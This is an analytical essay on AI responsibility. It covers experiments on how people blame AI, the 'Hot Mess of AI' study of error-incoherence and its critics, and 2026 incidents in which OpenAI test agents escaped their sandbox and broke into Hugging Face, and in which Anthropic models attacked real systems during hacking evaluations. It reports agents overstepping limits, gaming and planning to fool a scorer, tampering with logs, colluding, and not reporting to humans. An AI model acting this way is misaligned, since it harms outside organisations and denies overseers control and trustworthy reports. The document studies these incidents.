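Other experiments suggest that people are willing to blame machines. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments about bail decisions, with 200 people each. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans for the same task, although they assigned more of some other kinds of responsibility to the humans. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI and robots than to supervised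 ones, though they largely regarded the machines as unaware of what they did.

The reply to Ferguson depends on who chose the means, and Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied this in one of the studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version the user orders the hacking, in another the user asks only for money, and in the third the AI decides by itself to seek money and power. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

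| Who chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants' ratings depended heavily on who chose the means. If the AI had chosen the hacking, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. This suggests that many people wouldn't accept Ferguson's argument when the instruction was innocent, though it doesn't show that they would be right. The stories were fictional, and the participants lived in the UK or the US. The paper also reports recruiting 159 people for this study but analysing 162.

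People still judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks, the human's blame was about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. In another study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. This looks like Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, although the added contributors here were software.

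The versions in the table didn't mention a developer. Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Participants gave the developer high ratings as a cause in both cases. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money. In that version, they rated the developer and the AI about equally. At least in this story, people could regard the AI as a major cause and still hold its developer responsible, once they knew what the developer had done.

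## Whether AI errors scatter like accidents or lean in one direction

Carro and Lagnado told their participants what the AI in the story had chosen. After a real incident nobody has that information, and one deleted database can't show whether an agent went wrong by chance or tends to delete things. Giving the agent the same job thirty times would help. If it fails in a different way each time, its failures look like accidents, but if it makes the same wrong choice in most attempts, it probably learned something in training that favours that choice.

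In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated attempts to try to measure how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing, how much comes from inconsistency, and how the balance changes as models become more capable and tasks become harder. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

### Bias and variance

If a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too much, it has a *bias*, and stepping on it again won't help. If it shows a different number every time, it has *variance*, and the average of ten readings may be quite accurate. When statisticians measure error as the average squared distance from the right value, the two parts add up exactly:

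error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that is variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A score of 0 means a model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from differences between attempts. Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by keeping each model fixed and giving it the same question repeatedly, whereas statisticians often train a model several times.

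Suppose that two models take a set of programming tests, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Model A always fails the same 40% of the tests and always passes the rest. Model B passes every test 60% of the time. On each test, Model B's average score is 0.6, so

bias² = (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

variance = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
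| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.6 |

The two models would get the same overall score, but their users need different precautions. Users of Model A can learn which jobs not to give it, while users of Model B can rerun a failed job if they notice that it failed.

Hägele and colleagues used this squared version for programming. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on logarithms, which works with the probability the model gives each option. Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the typical distance between its individual predictions and that average. Other versions of the measure gave similar results.

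### Thirty attempts at each question

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in several sizes. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, and 500 real software problems to repair. Another set of questions asked about matters such as being disconnected or having one's training goals changed. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they put ten different sets of worked examples before the question and took three answers with each set.

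Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length across the tasks and models, though at different rates. On the software problems, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt at one question about being disconnected. They chose that example because the variance in its answers was among the highest in the set, so the model was steadier on most questions.

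Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer halves. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Both halves contain the same questions, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

In a subtler version of this objection, critics argue that a short argument may support only one of a question's answer options, while a long one can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of how the question is built, whichever model answered it. The paper's own data also suggest that length isn't the cause. With a setting that makes models reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may reason longer when they can't settle on an answer.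 Unusual length would still be a useful warning sign, and a company could have a person check an agent's longest runs.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging Model B's results in groups of four would cut its variance from 0.24 to 0.06 but leave its bias² at 0.16. This works for questions, but there is no way to average the changes that 32 agents make to one live database.

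### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on the easy questions but rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. The Gemma3 and Llama3 model families gave broadly similar results, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions.

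The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM calls this selective, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The criticism seems fair. In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better.

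The formula can also produce a rise in error-incoherence. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p × (1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is p. A model that improves from passing each test 60% of the time to passing each test 90% of the time goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on this measure, although it now fails a quarter as often. Wrong answer keys could have the opposite effect. If the key to a question is wrong, a good model will give the same correct answer every time, which counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys are right.

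They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, the models ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

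RobertM replies that a small model misses the bottom because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it is heading somewhere else on purpose. The objection is strong and applies beyond this experiment. A child who can't do long division will get every problem wrong, and on this measure her errors are all bias, but nobody would say she is pursuing a wrong goal. Thirty broken programs that all fail the same test also count as pure bias, even if each is broken in a different way. A low figure therefore shows that a model fails consistently, but doesn't show that it is pursuing a goal.

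### Asking people who is a hot mess

The paper also includes a survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in a 2023 essay. He proposed that more intelligent beings tend to behave less coherently, or to be more of a "hot mess", as he put it. Four people listed 60 things in total, each covering one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence, which he explained partly as how well one fixed set of goals accounts for what the thing does. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. The things ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent, among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike.

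The survey is evidence about how 11 people with similar scientific backgrounds use these words. It can't show how often an AI system repeats a mistake. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Simple things may also seem coherent because they are easy to describe. A sea anemone does so little that a single goal explains nearly all its behaviour. An observer who can't follow a crow's plan may think the crow is confused.

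The pattern could also come from how the organisations were chosen. Organisations that are neither clever nor well run rarely become famous enough to be listed. Among the famous ones, the less clever will therefore tend to be better run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

Even if AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable, that offers little protection. A city council that contradicts itself every month may still have the power to demolish the house of a woman who knows exactly what she wants. If capability grows faster than coherence declines, a more capable system will still be better at achieving its goals.

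### The prediction of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This failure is closer to an erratic operator's mistake than to one of Perrow's system accidents, in which each part may be working as specified.

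Researchers have offered two reasons to expect AI errors to scatter like accidents. The first is that a language model produces one step after another, and small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. They also argue that extremely few of the ways a system could behave over time involve consistently pursuing one fixed objective, so developers won't get such a system without a lot of effort.

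The argument from rarity proves little. As RobertM points out, using a reply written by an AI model, systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and developers have built those. Companies are also making the considerable effort that Hägele and colleagues mention, because customers pay for agents that can stick to a long job. A defender can answer that this effort reduces the number of errors but doesn't determine what the remaining ones look like. That is true, but it means we need experiments to answer the question.

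The prediction is also limited in scope. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap hardly existed in their tests, which had correct answers. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, this gap will come to dominate as models improve, because only the other sources of error shrink. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking. Someone who holds the agent view could accept nearly all of this. The model that learned to store the answers to ten automatic tests did so because its training rewarded it, and its failures will become more consistent as it gets better at this.

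### What the word "incoherent" suggests

The most common criticism is that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the everyday one. People call someone incoherent if he rambles or can't carry out a plan. A model that succeeds on 99% of attempts at every task and fails the rest at random has an error-incoherence of 0.99, but no one watching it would call it incoherent. RobertM describes a model whose variance is larger than its bias, though both are tiny, and asks why that should reassure anybody.

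In a reply beneath the essay, one of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and acknowledged that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for very capable AI. The team then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper, though the abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses the original term. They also edited the blog post, which now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

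The reply also distinguished consistency between attempts from consistency within one attempt. The difference matters a great deal for agents, because an agent could choose a different bad plan in each run and stick to it for hours. Its error-incoherence would then be high, even though it acted consistently within each run.

Errors that look random can also follow a rule the tester hasn't discovered. If a lamp goes out whenever a lorry passes, somebody who can't see the road will think it fails at random. In the poisoned-recipe experiment, a tester who didn't know about the fish would have seen only occasional bad answers. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples before each question and counted the resulting differences as variance. This is reasonable for measuring reliability, but some of the variance may be a consistent response to details the researchers had treated as irrelevant.

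### Different failures with the same score

A high figure can also combine failures that need different remedies. Suppose someone tells an agent at the start of a long job that a certain database is live, and two hundred steps later the agent deletes it. The agent may have lost track of the warning among everything that came after, or it may have taken the warning into account and deleted the database anyway. In another case, the agent may have had no warning but could have run one command to find out that customers were using the database.

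One critic of the paper suggests experiments to separate these cases. Testers could repeat the warning just before the dangerous step. If the agent then leaves the database alone, the earlier warning had probably faded, and better reminders might fix the problem. If the agent had no warning, testers could give it an easy way to ask about the database and see whether it does. Failures that persist after both changes would be the most worrying. The experiments would also help distinguish mistakes from misalignment, as Shah and colleagues do, because they show whether information changes what the agent does. The critic expects faded warnings to explain most of the rise in failures with length, but nobody seems to have tested this on the paper's data.

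### Rare failures and severe ones

An average over many questions can hide the one that matters. Imagine an agent that meets 1,000 kinds of situation. In 999 of them it fails 5% of the time, at random. In the remaining one, where it could switch off the system that monitors it, it always does so. If every failure counts equally,

total error = 999 × 0.05 + 1 = 50.95

total variance = 999 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.45

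error-incoherence = 47.45 ÷ 50.95 = 0.93.

Without the monitoring problem, the figure would be 0.95. A researcher would hardly notice a drop from 0.95 to 0.93, and might report that the agent's errors are nearly all accidents.

RobertM complains that the paper basically assumes away models that deliberately deceive their testers. The measure would still count a deceptive model's failures as bias, since the model consistently brings about the wrong result, but only if the tests include the situations in which it misbehaves. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the data would include only its unintentional mistakes.

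Even if AI errors scatter like accidents, they can still be severe. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and no machine there was pursuing a goal. The original version of the blog post included a warning that industrial accidents can cause serious harm, which the revised version omits.

Still, random failures are easier to guard against. Several independent checks together will catch nearly all of them, whereas an agent may learn to get around the checks. A company that expects accidents should invest in second opinions, backups and limits on damage. If it expects errors to lean in one direction, it also needs to change the training that produced them.

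### Evidence from agents at work

No published study seems to have repeated the whole experiment on newer models. Hägele and colleagues tested models that were leading in the summer of 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs. Some later research bears on parts of the question and suggests that agents' errors show both random scatter and a lean in one direction.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study by Mehta and colleagues in which agents answered questions by searching for information. Over ten runs of the same question, agents took an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, and inconsistent agents were more likely to fail. The agents therefore mostly repeated a few sequences, and different sequences can lead to the same answer. The 2026 paper extends the work beyond searching to 19 tasks with simulated tools that always give the same response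 to the same request, so any variation must come from the model.

Other evidence suggests that AI errors lean in one direction. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a safety gate blocked high-risk steps while agents worked on command-line tasks. After 42 of 60 blocked steps (70%), the agent proposed another risky step of the same kind within its next three steps. If the risky proposals had been isolated slips, most should not have recurred so soon. Tests like this could help explain the AWS interruption.

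Sixty cases is a small sample, however, and the figure needs a comparison. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to finish without a risky step, so a careful human might also have proposed one again. Summerfield and colleagues would presumably want to see how often agents repeat a harmless step after a gate blocks it. If that also happens 70% of the time, the result shows only that agents are persistent in general, not that they favor risky steps.

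Circumstances can also make bad behaviour more or less common. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which examines how a model's surroundings lead to unauthorised actions, cites a 2025 finding that greater pressure makes misaligned actions more frequent. Similarly, a driver who is late doesn't speed on every street, but he speeds more often than usual, and always to arrive sooner. AI errors can likewise have both a random part and a consistent part, so it is more useful to ask how strongly they lean, and in which direction, than whether they are random or consistent.

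### What would settle it

A better experiment would give current agents long, realistic jobs, run each job many times, and record what the agent did wrong as well as whether it failed. Thirty unrelated mistakes in thirty failed runs would support the accident view, while an agent that edited the tests in twenty of those runs would support the agent view, but the pass-or-fail score would be the same in both cases. The researchers would also need to block an agent's preferred route in some runs, change irrelevant details in others, and give more weight to failures that do more damage.

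Thirty runs of a job that takes a day use a lot of computing, and thirty may be far too few. If an agent does something dangerous in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in thirty runs is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Researchers could look for rare behaviour more efficiently by starting many runs just before the point where it might occur.

Comparing an agent's errors across different jobs might be the most informative test. A confused accountant's errors cost his employer money about as often as they save it, while an embezzler's errors nearly always favour the embezzler. If an agent's errors on unrelated jobs mostly raise its score or widen its access, chance is a poor explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests seems to fit this pattern, but METR defines cheating as something that improves the result, so its count leaves out errors that made the result worse, which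 a fair test would have to include.

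## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under each analogy

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case is useful for comparing explanations because two detailed accounts of it were published on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report on its own investigation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

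### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

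About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated in METR's tests.

Many of the tasks were effectively impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

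(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

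On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and over the next few days about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. They obtained private data, source code and more credentials. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

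Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had told the police but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network led to a new investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It said so publicly on 21 July.

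### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and had not known they were hacking. OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the main motive.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would give them clues.

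OpenAI was not using that kind of scorer. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and they say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

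The inquiry had other limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their conclusion about motive also fits the agents' actions, which are better evidence than the sorting. Agents working only to get the right flags had no reason to continue once they had them.

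### Five explanations of the same attack

| Comparison | Facts it explains | Facts it leaves out | Remedy | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or misconfiguration | The shared service had unknown weaknesses, and the test had impossible tasks | Agents found a new way out soon after the repair | Repair the software and the tasks | Whoever wrote the software or set up the test |
| System accident | Impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared service combined to cause harm | The agents went looking for gaps | Separate the parts and add independent safeguards | The designers of the whole set-up, or nobody |
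| Organisation chasing a target | Agents divided up the work, aimed at the score and rarely refused | No person created this organisation | Change the target and provide a way to report problems | Whoever chose the target |
| Agents pursuing a goal | Agents changed methods when blocked and ignored a rule they had noted | People had trained and equipped the agents | Retrain the model and treat it as a possible adversary | The model, or those who trained it |
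| A company's decisions | OpenAI saw warnings and carried on | The agents chose methods that nobody had ordered | Improve monitoring and make it easier to stop a test | OpenAI |

The bug explanation was good enough for OpenAI to act on it twice. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, and this helped JFrog's other customers too. It also rebuilt the service, wiping the old message board and blocking the route the agents had been using. The repair unintentionally tested what the agents would do without that route. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet by another route, and they had a new message board that same day.

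This is strong evidence against treating the intrusion as a single bug. It is weaker evidence that the agents were inventive, because the internal model had trained during the weeks when a message board was available. Agents that had never seen the old board may have inherited the habit through the model's weights.

OpenAI's own explanation makes the attack look more like a system accident. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. The shared service fits Charles Perrow's account of such accidents, because it was meant to deliver software packages but ended up connecting thousands of tests that should have been separate.

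Some invented numbers show why that connection mattered. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. If they can't communicate, about one of them will get in. If they can, the chance that at least one finds a way is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

and then all 1,200 can use it. Communication doesn't make the discovery itself more likely in this example, but it makes its consequences hundreds of times larger.

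"Unexpected" is harder to accept, given what OpenAI had seen in May and June. "Rare" also looks doubtful. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a later Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used ten further websites, including a chemistry teacher's, to leave each other messages. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but the behaviour that led to the attack was evidently more common than the attack.

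### An office that nobody set up

The agents' message board worked much like an office. When one agent was running out of budget, another with the same task and a large budget left took over. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents named "owners" for shared equipment and could veto each other's plans. When one asked permission to email a real person for access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed.

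Like the staff of a bad office, the agents worked hard on what they thought the examiner would check and didn't report problems to humans. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, but none of these agents did. Their reasons included that reporting wasn't their task and that they could see no way to do it. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

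During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. The investigators describe one that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Such high participation is what one would expect if copies of a model tend to comply or object together. In an office of 533 people, someone would probably have reported the attack to the police or a newspaper.

The comparison to an official who only cares about his own targets fits less well where agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Some tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether a replacement would appear. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents, which may explain this behavior. Several of these agents had also concluded that their own score was already lost, so they sacrificed less than it seems.

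A better-run test could have reduced some of the pressure to cheat by giving agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. But this only helps if the examiners know which tasks are impossible, since otherwise agents may learn to give up on hard ones.

### A goal with a known history

The agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One acknowledged this, then justified going on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back in part. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using the stolen credentials. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is consistent with the goal Wijk and colleagues describe, because wrecking the machines would have revealed nothing about the scorer.

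OpenAI's investigation also suggests how the models came to behave like this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no button for that. The agent gained more control of the computer than it should have had and changed the time. OpenAI says the models received rewards in cases like these, and that this kind of probing became more frequent during one training run.

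With the missing file in May and the ExploitGym tasks in July, this makes several unrelated jobs in which agents went wrong in the same direction, by using forbidden means to finish the task. The examples come from a search for this behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happened, but its rise during training is hard to explain as chance.

None of this requires the agents to have formed their own goals. In an essay summarised by The Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that capable AI would not necessarily escape human control, concede that companies have been worse at basic controls than they expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. But they don't think humans are losing control, because the agents were still working on tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and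 there is little evidence that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

The agents' attempts to falsify records support this narrower reading. At least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful tests of doing so. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though agents also discussed evading Hugging Face's automatic defences.

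### What OpenAI decided

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The record supports this. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI's staff knew in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, in late June that agents had an improvised message board, and in early July that agents had taken over a service. The company still restarted the tests on 7 July.

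According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Kroll and colleagues found the same failure in older disasters, where bad news didn't reach the people who could act on it. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had used such monitoring before, but mainly on its own programmers' use of AI, not on research tests.

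These facts move the incident from accidental towards negligent on Scott and Yampolskiy's scale. OpenAI comes close to agreeing when it says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a reasonable defence of the decision on 27 June but a weaker defence of the decision on 7 July, because by then OpenAI had evidence that agents had taken control of part of its network.

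This explanation is incomplete, however. OpenAI's decisions gave the agents an opportunity, time and a tendency to persist, but no one at the company chose Hugging Face as a target. Under the same managers, agents that gave up on the impossible tasks after a few hours would have done no harm.

### Whether the agents did as they were told

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's instructions allowed one method, and the agents used others. They discussed the restriction at length, and one noted that the user had authorised an attack on the target server and not on Hugging Face. These findings don't support the argument Andrew Ferguson of the FTC made in September that supposedly rogue systems had been following instructions.

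In the claim's defence, agents on the message board also received instructions from each other. Wijk and colleagues think that some may have treated these as real because of their training in teamwork. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, so this can't be the whole explanation. The agents that gave the instructions also had no authority from OpenAI to do so.

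The claim holds up better in Bernard Montel's version, which refers to training instead of instructions, because OpenAI's training had rewarded some agents for using forbidden means. Similarly, a salesman whose firm forbids lying but pays him a bonus for every sale he lies to get will learn that lying is rewarded. The bonuses make the firm more responsible for his lies, but the firm still didn't tell him to lie.

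Clearer instructions might still have helped a good deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, though even one agent with a message board may be enough for an intrusion.

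### "A byproduct" and "lost control"

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said at a conference in November that "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times.

These descriptions mostly concern different things, though they sound opposed. Russell also said that the agents stole information because OpenAI had asked them to do well in an exam, which is nearly OpenAI's own explanation of the cause. He adds a claim about the result.

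"Unintended" is true of OpenAI's staff, but Dobbe asked of another report whose intentions the word referred to, and that question matters here too. The agents planned the attack, divided up the work and kept at it for days. "Byproduct" is accurate in that harming Hugging Face was not one of their aims. But nobody at a factory sets out to make its smoke thicker, whereas hundreds of agents worked on getting deeper into Hugging Face.

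Russell is right that agents took over part of OpenAI's computing. On 19 July they gained full control of one cluster of machines in its research environment. He also said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back" to do this. But according to OpenAI, attempts on its own systems began on 9 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model and used what earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customers' data.

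A United Nations panel, as Hindustan Times summarises it, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This definition partly fits, because for eleven days OpenAI didn't know that agents were acting on the internet and so didn't constrain them. But about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, its staff began stopping the tests, and the agents did not prevent this. "Lost track" would be more accurate for most of the period, which is still alarming because a company can't stop agents it hasn't noticed.

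The word "byproduct" fits one later disclosure poorly. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent, after losing its earlier context, had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. No task in the published summary explains the programs. OpenAI suspects they were a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. If so, the cause was a part of training unrelated to cheating on a test. One case of unexecuted programs is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every such incident comes from trying too hard to finish a job.

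### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents. In each, the model had to find a hidden flag by hacking, and it was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the machines online.

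Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This fairly describes how they began, because Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment. If an agent attacks a real company because it was told that everything is simulated, the people who set up the test should have made sure it couldn't do real harm.

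The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognised this and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered this, then decided it was in a simulation |
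| An internal research model | Broke into a company after scanning about 9,000 targets | Recognised this and stopped |

The misconfiguration was the same in all three incidents, so it can't explain why one model stopped and another didn't. Anthropic points out that the scenarios also differed, and three cases aren't an experiment, but they show that stopping was possible.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then found reasons to think the internet wasn't real, including that the computer's calendar showed 2026. By Shah and colleagues' test, each incident began as a mistake. But Opus 4.7 was no longer making a mistake once it recognised that it was dealing with a real company, and Mythos 5 was hardly making one, because it had the relevant information and reasoned its way into dismissing it.

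In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro, the model accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the test, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model then broke into an outside machine, collected credentials and changed settings until its budget ran out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

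The set-up left a connection open and also took away the model's way of giving up. But people who can't hand in an exam don't normally break into someone else's property. The misconfigurations explain why the model was still running and what it could reach, but not why it treated someone else's machine as an acceptable target.

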